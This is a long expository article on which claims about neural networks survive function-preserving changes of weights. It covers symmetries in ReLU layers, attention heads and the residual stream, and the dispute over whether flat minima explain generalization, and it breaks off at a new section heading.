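# Which claims about neural networks survive a change of parameterization

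## One function, many sets of weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers (the pixel values of an image, or codes for the words of a text) and returns another list, such as a score for each possible next word. It computes the output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of adjustable numbers called weights, adds adjustable constants called biases, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and each position in a layer that holds one is a neuron. Training starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples.

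A network's weights determine the function it computes, but many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Even someone who knew the network's output for every input could therefore narrow the weights down only to a class of equivalent settings. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a set of notes, describes such weights with the statisticians' term "un-identified".

Researchers describe trained networks in many ways that go beyond their outputs. They may report that a network lies in a flat part of the loss surface, that it is simple, that one neuron detects faces, or that a certain direction among the activations represents deception. Some of these descriptions, but not all, would have to change if an engineer rewrote the network with different weights that compute the same function. A claim that a model will behave safely on new inputs is about its outputs, so if the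 evidence for it is a quantity that such a rewrite can alter, the argument needs a further step to connect that quantity to the outputs.

### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is

f(x) = a·max(0, wx).

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A single ReLU neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a computes a·max(0, wx). Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with desired output 1, and the loss is half the squared error. When w > 0, the output at x = 1 is aw, so the loss is ½(aw − 1)².

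With (w, a) = (1, 1), the network computes max(0, x). With (w, a) = (10, 0.1), it computes 0.1·max(0, 10x), which is also max(0, x). The two settings agree on every input, not just the training example. Any setting (c, 1/c) with positive c computes the same function, so the perfect solutions form a curve, the half of the hyperbola aw = 1 where both weights are positive.

Networks along that curve still differ in many ways. At x = 1 the neuron's activation is 1 in one network and 10 in the other. The pair of weights has length 1.41 in the first and about 10 in the second. The loss also rises at different rates as the weights move away from the two points, and this difference is the source of a long dispute about flatness. The product aw stays the same. A quantity that keeps its value under every change in a stated class is an invariant of that class. The orbit of a setting of the weights is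 the set of all settings that those changes can reach from it.

### What "reparameterization" can mean

Papers use the word "reparameterization" for at least three operations, and results about one do not automatically carry over to another.

Multiplying w by c and dividing a by c is a symmetry. It moves the weights to another point in the same parameter space without changing the loss function L, and the loss is equal at both points. That is, L(θ) = L(T(θ)), where θ is the list of weights and T is this rescaling.

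A change of coordinates describes the same network with different parameters. For w above 0, let p = aw and q = w. The setting (w, a) = (10, 0.1) then becomes (p, q) = (1, 10), and the loss becomes ½(p − 1)². *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) describes a change of coordinates as a smooth invertible map φ from the old parameter space to a new one. The loss at a point ψ in the new space is L̂(ψ) = L(φ⁻¹(ψ)). Practitioners often make such changes. Weight normalization, for example, stores a vector of weights as a length and a direction.

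Changing the parameterization leaves the loss at corresponding points equal by construction, but it generally changes the path of gradient descent, the determinant of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives, which records curvature) and the peak of a probability density over weights. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute these changes to leaving out the metric, the rule for measuring lengths in parameter space. The metric is the identity matrix in the usual coordinates, so people omit it from their formulas and then forget to convert it when they change coordinates. Once they write it down and convert it, the geometric statements agree in both sets of coordinates. That seems right, but it only deals with two descriptions of one point. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two different points, and writing out the ordinary metric does not make them alike. Kristiadi and colleagues leave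 symmetries to later work.

The remaining operation multiplies the activations h entering a weight matrix W by an invertible matrix R, then undoes the multiplication: Wh = (WR⁻¹)(Rh). The output is unchanged, and WR⁻¹ can be stored in place of W, but an earlier part of the network has to produce Rh instead of h. If h comes directly from another weight matrix, that matrix can absorb R, but if h comes from a nonlinear function, R often has to remain a separate multiplication. Bento and Seabra (2026) face this problem in *Gauge Quant*, where they rotate activations in the feedforward layers of language models. They have to apply the rotation each time the model runs, which adds 3.2 to 5.1% to the layer's running time at the size of LLaMA-2 7B. The modified model computes the original function, but it doesn't correspond to any setting of the original architecture's weights.

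### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Two consecutive layers compute W₂σ(W₁x + b), where the nonlinearity σ acts on each entry separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, one that only reorders a list. Then the replacement

W₁ → PW₁, b → Pb, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

lists the neurons in a different order and changes nothing else. A layer of n neurons has n! such orderings. The symmetry holds for any σ, provided every neuron uses the same one.

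ReLU also allows scaling, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for positive c. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged, as in the two-weight network. Each hidden neuron therefore adds one dimension along which the weights can change without changing the function.

Many language models replace ReLU with smoother functions, for which the scaling symmetry is only approximate. One is GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With GELU in the two-weight network, the output at x = 1 is 0.841 for weights (1, 1) but 1.000 for (10, 0.1). At x = 3 the outputs are 2.996 and 3.000, so the symmetry is nearly exact away from the bend at zero. Tanh is an odd function, so negating a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the output exactly unchanged.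 Gated layers, which Bento and Seabra study, multiply the output of a nonlinear branch by the output of a linear one. Scaling the linear branch up and the following matrix down by the same factor also leaves the output exactly unchanged, whatever the nonlinearity in the other branch.

With nonlinear activations such as ReLU, the next layer generally cannot undo a rotation applied before the activation. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, ask which invertible matrices A have a partner B with σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, which would let the next layer undo A. If σ is the identity, every invertible matrix qualifies. For ReLU, A must be a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and for the sigmoid, A must be a permutation matrix. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear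 Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, likewise allow only permutations for GELU.

Rotating a layer's values before a ReLU can change the output in a way that no matrix applied afterward can undo. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two inputs produce (0, −1) and (1, −1) before the ReLU. The ReLU turns these into (0, 0) and (1, 0). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, −0.71) and (1.41, 0), and the ReLU gives (0.71, 0) and (1.41, 0). The second result is now twice the first, so any matrix that maps the first back to (0, 0) also maps the second to (0, 0) instead of (1, 0).

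Godfrey and colleagues also transformed one layer of a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy, froze everything up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. Random permutations with scalings reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Feedforward layers process each vector separately and have the symmetries just described. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several heads, and each head has four weight matrices. For a token with vector x, the head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The head turns the scores into proportions,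 averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by the output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream.

Only products of matrices matter here. The score between x and y is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, so for any invertible matrix M the replacement

W_Q → MW_Q, W_K → (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K

leaves every score alone. For any invertible N, the replacement

W_V → NW_V, W_O → W_O N⁻¹

leaves the output alone. Heads can also trade places within the layer. Some papers give a smaller set. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list only rotations and reflections for queries and keys, because they apply the same matrix to both. Letting the key matrix take the inverse transpose recovers the rest.

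In a head of width 64, M and N each have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, so there are 8,192 free dimensions along which the weights can vary without changing the function. If the model's vectors have length 768, the head has 196,608 weights, so about 4% of its dimensions are free.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most recent models use, reduces this number. It makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens by splitting the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. This places a distance-dependent rotation between the query and key matrices, so M cancels only if it commutes with all of these rotations. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that M must then act on each pair separately, and can only rotate the pair and scale both entries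 by the same factor. That leaves two numbers for each of the 32 pairs, which reduces the head's total from 8,192 to 64 + 4,096 = 4,160. The older sinusoidal encoding, which adds a fixed vector to the input at each position, leaves the full 8,192. Bento and Seabra count half as many query-key dimensions under RoPE because they allow rotations but not scaling. They also note that in grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values, those heads must also share one value-output rotation.

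The residual stream itself can be rotated. Between layers, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation R does not change a vector's length, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x). *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that such a transformer computes the same function if every matrix W that writes to the stream, starting with the embedding that turns tokens into vectors, becomes RW, and every matrix W that reads from it becomes WRᵀ. Each reading matrix cancels R before the next nonlinearity is applied. For a stream of width 4,096, these rotations have about 8.4 million free dimensions. Engineers already use them, for instance to remove a few extreme activations that make models hard to compress, as in *QuaRot* (2024).

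The same rotation must apply throughout the network, because each layer adds its output to the stream, and the terms of a sum must use the same axes. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) extends the symmetry to a separate rotation for each layer, but only by adding a rotation to every skip connection, the path that carries the stream past a layer. This added rotation is another inserted map, which an ordinary transformer has nowhere to store.

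RMSNorm usually has learned gains, one multiplier per coordinate. After a rotation, the gains would have to become a full matrix, but the architecture stores only a list. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay as separate parameters and no two coordinates share the same gains throughout the network, the only rotations or reflections still available are those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. No two coordinates shared all their gains in any of the five public models Sweeney checked. But one can also multiply the gains into the matrices applied to the normalized vector and set every gain to 1. This preserves the function and makes all rotations available, though a model that uses one matrix for both input and output embeddings would then need two. So whether a language model's residual stream has rotational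 symmetry depends on whether absorbing the gains this way counts as an allowed change.

LayerNorm, the predecessor of RMSNorm, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others, so only rotations that leave that direction fixed commute with LayerNorm. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this restriction by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which turns the model into an RMSNorm model that computes the same function.

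François and Ravera treat a rotation of the residual stream as a change of the frame used to describe the activations, not as a redundancy in the parameters. Ashkboos and colleagues change the weights themselves, storing and running different matrices. Both accounts are correct, since one can either describe the same activations in new axes or change the weights. The same formula therefore appears in the literature both as a coordinate change and as a symmetry.

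### Does the function determine the rest?

The symmetries above change a network's weights without changing its function. The converse question is whether two networks with the same function must be related by one of these symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the answers. Results from the early 1990s show that, under fairly mild conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips.

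ReLU networks are messier. Generic ReLU networks are often said to be determined up to permutation and scaling, and a new theorem supports much of that claim. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of weight settings, and so a set of positive volume, where the claim is true. Such an architecture can therefore vary its function in as many independent directions as it has parameters, minus one for each hidden neuron because of scaling. The theorem doesn't cover the two-weight network, which has a single input, but that network fits the pattern, with two weights, one hidden neuron, and one number, aw, that matters.

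"Generic" normally means everything outside a set of zero volume, but that is too strong a claim here. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of settings with further continuous freedom, in networks from which no neuron can be removed, so the exceptions can have nonzero volume. Experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite suggest that the probability of having no hidden freedom increases with width and decreases with depth.

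Other exceptions are easy to build by hand. If a = 0 in the two-weight network, the output is zero whatever w is, and if w = 0 it is zero whatever a is. Scaling cannot turn (3, 0) into (0, 5), though both compute the zero function. Another exception is the two-neuron network a₁·max(0, w₁x) + a₂·max(0, w₂x) with w₁ and w₂ positive. Both neurons are active exactly when x > 0, so only the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ affects the output. The weights that compute a given function therefore form a three-dimensional set, and scaling accounts for only two of those dimensions. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) reports that the absence of such "twin" neurons is a necessary condition for identifiability.

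Trained networks may well lie near degenerate points like these. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream of LLaMA-2 70B, deleted up to 25% of the model's parameters, and kept 99% of its performance on a set of tasks. This redundancy is approximate and was measured only on those tasks, so it does not show that the model has an exact extra symmetry. But it suggests that a theorem about typical weights could be a poor guide to trained ones.

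For attention, Tran and colleagues give a converse both with and without RoPE. Without RoPE, if all the matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same query-key product, then two attention layers that compute the same function differ only by the head swaps and invertible matrices above. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reach the same group for the attention used in GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA and Qwen. "Complete" refers to the attention heads. The group leaves out reordering feedforward neurons and rotating the residual stream, so it is not a full list of symmetries for a whole language model.

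### Survival under a named class of changes

A claim survives a class of changes if it stays true under every change in the class. "Survives" means little unless the class is specified. The table tests five claims about an image classifier with a ReLU hidden layer against three classes of changes, which widen from left to right. In the last column, the entries of the transformed list of activations replace neurons.

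| Claim | Reordering neurons | Reordering and positive scaling | Any invertible matrix inserted after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 17 is active on cat pictures | fails | fails | fails |
| Some neuron's activation exceeds 5 on this picture | survives | fails | fails |
| Some neuron is active on cat pictures and no others | survives | survives | fails |
| Some weighted sum of activations is positive on cat pictures and no others | survives | survives | survives |
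| The network labels this picture "cat" | survives | survives | survives |

Allowing more changes of parameterization can rule out claims but never add any, because a claim must still hold under all the earlier changes as well as the new ones. If we also allowed arbitrary nonlinear re-encodings of the activations, the claim about weighted sums would fail, and only the claim about the label would survive.

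Some disagreements depend on which class is chosen. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* raises the worry that unit 37 of a network might represent somebody's grandmother only by luck, because equivalent networks contain no such unit. This worry applies if networks have something like a rotational symmetry. The residual stream has one, but the hidden neurons of a ReLU layer do not, and the known symmetries of that layer only renumber and rescale unit 37. Removing the unit altogether requires inserting a matrix that the architecture cannot absorb or finding one of the exceptional settings from the previous section.

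The strict class contains only weights that give the same outputs on every input, and relaxing that requirement widens the class. Zhao and colleagues define looser symmetries that preserve only the loss, only the outputs on one batch of data, or only an average over a data distribution. For example, if x = 1 is the only training example, max(0, x) and x count as equivalent because both output 1, but at x = −1 they output 0 and −1. Claims about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs hold across the strict class but can fail in the looser ones, so the strict class is usually the right starting point for safety work.

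Some objects are equivariant, meaning that they change with the coordinates in a known way and still represent the same thing. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function, so an intervention that adds to the first has to subtract from the second. Sweeney tested this with an adapter, a small learned update to a model's weights, which let a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model judge the sentiment of sentences with an accuracy of 0.945. Sweeney then reordered the model's coordinates and flipped signs. The adapter scored 0.944 when converted by the full rule, but 0.523, no better than the model without the adapter, when the conversion got the order right and ignored the signs. So a claim about a direction can be sound even though the direction's numbers change with the coordinates, provided the claim comes with the rule for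 converting them.

Whether a claim survives also depends on what it is about. "The output at x = 2 is 2" is about the function, so by definition it survives every function-preserving change. "The hidden activation at x = 1 is 10" is about the internals, and whether it survives depends on the class of changes. "The weights are large" and "these two models are far apart" are about weight values, and such claims are usually the most fragile. Theus and colleagues took vision transformers and GPT-2 models from independent training runs and first undid the symmetries between them. The loss then stayed low along straight lines in weight space between the models, in some cases with no barrier, so part of what had separated them was arbitrary labelling.

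Claims about training can depend on which of several equivalent settings a network starts from, because an ordinary training rule works on the stored weights. Suppose the two-weight network starts at either (1, 0.5) or (10, 0.05). Both give aw = 0.5, so the function and the loss are the same. One step of gradient descent with step size 0.01 takes the first network to aw = 0.506 and the second to aw = 1.000, which nearly solves the problem. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, also treats equivalent settings differently. The sum is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The effect is large enough in practice that people design training methods around it. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, compute each update in rotated coordinates and then rotate it back, and they report training language models 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as with AdamW, the standard method.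 A claim that one starting point trains faster than another can be true even though it does not survive rescaling.

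## Flat minima and the rescaling counterexample

A network can perform well on its training examples and still do badly on new ones. The difference is called the generalization gap, and researchers would like to predict it from the trained weights alone. An old proposal is that the gap is smaller when training stops at a flat minimum, where the loss stays low if the weights move a little, than at a sharp one, where the loss rises quickly.

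The usual argument for this runs as follows:

1. The weights of a flat minimum take fewer bits to write down than those of a sharp one.
2. A network that takes fewer bits to write down overfits less, meaning that it stores fewer accidents of its training examples.
3. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a random batch of examples at each step, tends to end in flat minima.
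4. So networks trained with SGD generalize well.

### Bits and precision

The part about bits comes from *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997). Suppose a sender is transmitting a network whose output barely changes when a certain weight moves by up to Δ in either direction. The sender then needs to specify only a small interval around that weight. To do this, the sender cuts the range of values the weight may take in half, writes 1 or 0 for the half that contains the weight, and repeats until the remaining interval lies within Δ of the weight. Each halving adds one bit to the message, so doubling the tolerance shortens it by one bit. Over all the weights, the message length is a constant minus the logarithm of the volume of a box whose sides are the tolerances. A flat minimum has a large box, so it can be described in fewer bits.

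Hochreiter and Schmidhuber get from short messages to less overfitting through the minimum description length principle, which favours the hypothesis with the shortest combined description of itself and its errors. They also give a Bayesian version. If weights are drawn at random, a function that many weight settings compute is more likely to come up, and they postulate that the functions worth learning tend to be of this kind. A function's probability is the total over all the weight settings that compute it, so it depends only on the function and on how the weights are drawn. But their algorithm uses only the neighbourhood of one weight setting, and their assumption that this neighbourhood is a good stand-in for the total makes the argument depend on the parameterization.

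Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested flat minimum search on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no method can get the error rate below 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained with flat minimum search ended at most 0.25 points above it. This is evidence for looking for flat minima on purpose, but not that ordinary training finds them. They believed the opposite, writing that conventional gradient descent "runs away" from flat regions.

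### Large batches and small ones

The evidence that SGD finds flat minima came almost twenty years later, from work on a practical problem. Engineers can split a large batch across many processors, but networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) investigated why. They trained six classifiers with Adam, a common variant of SGD, until the loss stopped improving. They trained each one five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training data.

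To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss, letting each weight wᵢ move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1). They defined sharpness as 100 times the rise in loss, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum. The table gives their averages for ε = 0.001.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
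|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 images | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 images | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 images | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 images | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

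Large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six cases, but a larger increase in sharpness didn't always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, the large-batch minimum was 167 times as sharp as the small-batch one, and test accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower. For the shallow CIFAR-100 network, the large-batch minimum was only 9 times as sharp, but accuracy was 3.1 points lower.

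Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the slope estimates from small batches, which they say knocks the weights out of narrow basins until they land in one too wide to leave. To check this, they trained with small batches, saved the weights after each pass through the data, and continued from each save with large batches. Continuing from an early save led to a sharp minimum and poor accuracy. After enough small-batch training, the large-batch runs ended in flatter minima and reached better accuracy.

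That is decent evidence that batch size affects where training ends up. Whether flatness causes the better accuracy is less clear, because in one of their own follow-ups a sharp minimum did not come with worse accuracy. When they added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images to the training data, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% accuracy with large batches and 89.82% with small ones, yet the sharpness of the large-batch minimum was still 469. The accuracy gap also turned out to be avoidable, although it had seemed to persist however long training ran, according to the summary of these findings in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017). *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes later experiments that traced the gap to too few weight updates, and others that used batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet without losing accuracy.

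### Three measures of flatness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected to the idea of flatness itself. They examined three ways of measuring it at a minimum θ with loss L(θ):

- the volume of the connected region around θ where the loss stays below L(θ) + ε
- the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, or its trace
- the largest rise in loss within distance ε of θ, divided by 1 + L(θ), which is a simplified form of Keskar's measure

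At a minimum of the loss, all the slopes are zero, so a small step δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular, and a step of length t along one with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λt². The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and the trace, the sum of H's diagonal entries, is the sum of the curvatures along the eigenvectors.

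The loss of the two-weight network is ½(aw − 1)². Its second derivative is a² with respect to w and w² with respect to a, and the mixed derivative is 2aw − 1. On the curve of perfect solutions, aw = 1, so the mixed derivative equals aw and the Hessian has rows (a², aw) and (aw, w²). Its eigenvalues are a² + w² and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is tangent to the curve, along which the loss doesn't change.

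The other eigenvalue is 2 at (w, a) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Both settings give the same function, but the second minimum is about fifty times as sharp as the first. At (c, 1/c) the eigenvalue is c² + 1/c², which is at least 2 and has no upper limit.

### What rescaling does to each measure

The same thing happens in any network with a ReLU hidden layer. Let θ₁ be the layer's incoming weights and θ₂ its outgoing ones. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α). Differentiating both sides twice shows that rescaling divides the Hessian's second derivatives with respect to θ₁ by α², multiplies those with respect to θ₂ by α², and leaves the mixed ones the same.

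If the Hessian at a minimum isn't zero, it has a positive diagonal entry γ. If γ belongs to a weight in θ₁, a small α turns it into γ/α², which can be as large as we like. A large α has the same effect if γ belongs to a weight in θ₂. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as every diagonal entry, so it grows too, and so does the trace. Every such minimum therefore has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp by either measure.

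Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling a deeper network can make many directions steep, which matters because a single steep direction among millions might count for little. They shrink every layer except one and enlarge that one to compensate. If the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, at least r − n eigenvalues can be pushed above any bound. This guarantees nothing when r is no larger than n, and biases can also reduce the number, but in a thin, deep network most of the eigenvalues could be made this large.

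For the ball measure, rescaling can shrink the incoming weights until their norm is ε. A ball of radius ε then includes the point where they are all zero. At that point the hidden layer passes nothing on, so the network gives the same output for every input, and the highest loss in the ball is at least that of the best constant guess. In the two-weight network, the same thing happens when the outgoing weight is small. With a radius of 0.1, the highest loss in the ball around (1, 1) is about 0.011, but the ball around (10, 0.1) includes (10, 0), where the output is zero and the loss is 0.5.

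The argument also applies to Keskar's original box, since every weight there can move by at least ε. But the box grows with the weights, which reduces the effect. For ε = 0.001, the loss rises about nine times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), while the eigenvalue is fifty times as large. If the tolerance were ε|wᵢ| without the added 1, the loss would rise equally at both points, and several corrected measures use this idea. Keskar and colleagues also searched random 100-dimensional slices of the weight space and found the large-batch minima 12 to 84 times as sharp as the small-batch minima. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar counterexample for this random-slice measure.

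Volume fails in a different way because it is infinite for every minimum, except degenerate ones where a whole layer is zero. In the two-weight network with ε = 0.005, the low-loss region is a strip along the hyperbola where aw lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Between w = 1 and w = 10, its area is 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. Between w = 10 and w = 100, the strip is ten times as long and a tenth as wide, so it adds another 0.46. Each further tenfold increase in w adds the same area, so the total is infinite.

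The general proof starts with a small box of low loss around the minimum, with volume v. Rescaling maps the box to another region of equally low loss, with volume vα^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incoming and outgoing weights. Because α can vary continuously, all these copies of the box belong to one connected low-loss region. If n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes a copy's volume arbitrarily large. If they are equal, every copy has volume v, but repeated rescaling by a large enough α produces infinitely many copies that don't overlap, so their total volume is infinite. In both cases the minimum is infinitely flat, so this measure of flatness can't be used to distinguish good minima from bad ones.

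This refutes Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of a flat minimum as a large connected region, but their algorithm computed only the box of tolerances, which is finite. In the two-weight network, rescaling doesn't change the box's volume. The tolerance of w is proportional to 1/a and that of a to 1/w, so going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) requires 3.3 fewer bits for one weight and 3.3 more for the other. These changes cancel only when a neuron has as many incoming weights as outgoing ones. If a neuron has 1,000 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones shortens the message by 990 bits without changing the function.

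The networks in Keskar's experiments are even more vulnerable to the rescaling counterexample. All six use batch normalization, which brings each neuron's input to a standard size across the batch, so multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a constant has no effect, and no other weights have to change to compensate. Dinh and colleagues analyze weight normalization, which has the same property, and expect batch normalization to behave similarly. In networks with this property, every minimum has equivalents that are as sharp or as flat as one likes.

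### Changing the coordinates

Dinh and colleagues' second argument requires neither ReLUs nor symmetry. Flatness depends on the coordinates we use for the weights, and we can choose them freely. In the coordinates p = aw and q = w, the loss of the two-weight network is ½(p − 1)², and the curvature is 1 at both of our solutions. In the coordinates P = w(aw − 1) and q = w, the loss is ½(P/q)² and the curvature is 1/q², which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1). The second solution is now a hundred times as flat as the first, although it was fifty times as sharp in the original coordinates.

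Under a general change of coordinates, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones. J can vary from point to point, so a change of coordinates can sharpen or flatten one minimum without affecting the others. Dinh and colleagues do this with a map that stretches or squeezes space inside a small ball around the minimum and leaves everything outside the ball unchanged. By repeating this, they can put any finite set of isolated minima in any order of sharpness.

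This result is more general mathematically, but it proves less about practice. Granziol (2020) points out in *Flatness is a False Friend* that reparameterization changes gradients as freely as Hessians. Nobody concludes from this that gradient descent can't work, and engineers don't switch parameterizations halfway through training. Nobody trains in the coordinates (P, q) that a sceptic might use to rank minima. Converting the metric along with the coordinates, as Kristiadi and colleagues recommend, solves the problem by making flatness the same in both parameterizations.

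Granziol uses the same reply against rescaling, where it seems weaker. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two points in the space that training searches, so the coordinates haven't changed and converting the metric doesn't help. Ordinary training can reach both kinds of point. Gradient descent with small steps from (1, 0.5) ends near (1.20, 0.83), where the curvature is 2.1. From (10, 0.05), which computes the same function as (1, 0.5), it ends near (10, 0.1), where the curvature is 100.

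The coordinate argument still matters when engineers can choose the parameterization, as with weight normalization. Two teams could train networks that compute the same function, one with weight normalization and one without, and report different sharpness.

### Which premise fails

Dinh and colleagues trace the trouble to the older Bayesian argument for flat minima, which Hinton and van Camp gave in 1993. There, the cost of describing the weights is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

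∫ p(w|D) log [p(w|D) / p(w)] dw,

where p(w) is a distribution over weights chosen before training (the prior) and p(w|D) is the distribution after seeing the data D (the posterior). A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Suppose the prior spreads one weight evenly over an interval of length 10 and the posterior narrows it to length 0.1. The divergence is log 100. In units a tenth the size, the lengths are 100 and 1, and the divergence is still log 100, but the minimum now looks ten times as wide.

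Flatness measures the width of the posterior and ignores the prior. This is harmless if the prior is uniform, because the prior then adds only a constant. But a prior that is uniform in one set of coordinates generally isn't uniform in another, so choosing coordinates means implicitly choosing a prior. PAC-Bayes bounds on generalization include the prior, which fixes this problem but not the one with rescaling. If the prior stays fixed while the weights are rescaled from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), the divergence between the posterior and the prior can change.

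So the premise about bits fails. A flat minimum takes fewer bits to specify in a code fixed beforehand, but those bits describe a particular setting of the weights, and generalization depends on the function. To send the function, the sender can use whichever equivalent weights take the fewest bits. A flat minimum therefore shows that the function has a short description, but a sharp minimum doesn't rule one out. "This network generalizes well because its minimum is flat" can't be a claim about the function, since it doesn't survive positive rescaling of the hidden neurons.

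The claim that flatter minima tend to generalize better can survive as a statistical claim about the minima that training reaches. The theorems show that good minima have sharp equivalents, but they don't establish how often SGD ends up at them. Only experiments can settle whether the correlation holds, and the results are mixed. Separately, sharpness may also affect whether training is stable at a given step size.

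Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and a newer optimizer called Muon. At a fixed step size, runs that ended with a larger top eigenvalue also had a larger generalization gap, with correlations from 0.27 for Adam to 0.49 for SGD. Between optimizers, sharpness varied a lot without a matching change in the gap. The correlation disappeared when they gradually reduced the step size during training, which also raised SGD's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.92.

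In other experiments, sharper minima generalize better. Granziol trained logistic regression on MNIST with three strengths of weight decay. As the strength increased, validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94.00% and then 94.08%, while the largest eigenvalue rose from 12.26 to 14.17 and then 15.84. Logistic regression has no hidden layer, so the cause is the loss function, not the rescaling symmetry. Multiplying all the weights by a number above 1 doesn't change any predicted label but makes the model more confident, and on examples it gets right, both the loss and its curvature shrink towards zero. Weight decay limits this shrinkage by keeping the weights small. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports a similar result in large-scale experiments, where regularized models often had sharper minima and could generalize better.

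In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on small and large parts of the same dataset, then measured the volume of each minimum in the loss on the small part. They counted only the region reachable in straight lines from the minimum, which avoids the infinite volumes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on more data sat in smaller, sharper minima of the small-data loss and generalized much better. Networks trained on extra examples with wrong labels also sat in smaller minima, but generalized worse. When Fan and colleagues varied the batch size instead, networks in larger minima tended to have higher test accuracy, as Keskar's results would suggest. So the direction of the correlation between volume and generalization depends on what made the minima differ. Anyone who offers flatness as evidence that a model will generalize has to show that the correlation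 holds for the way that model was trained.

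## Sharpness measures that respect symmetry

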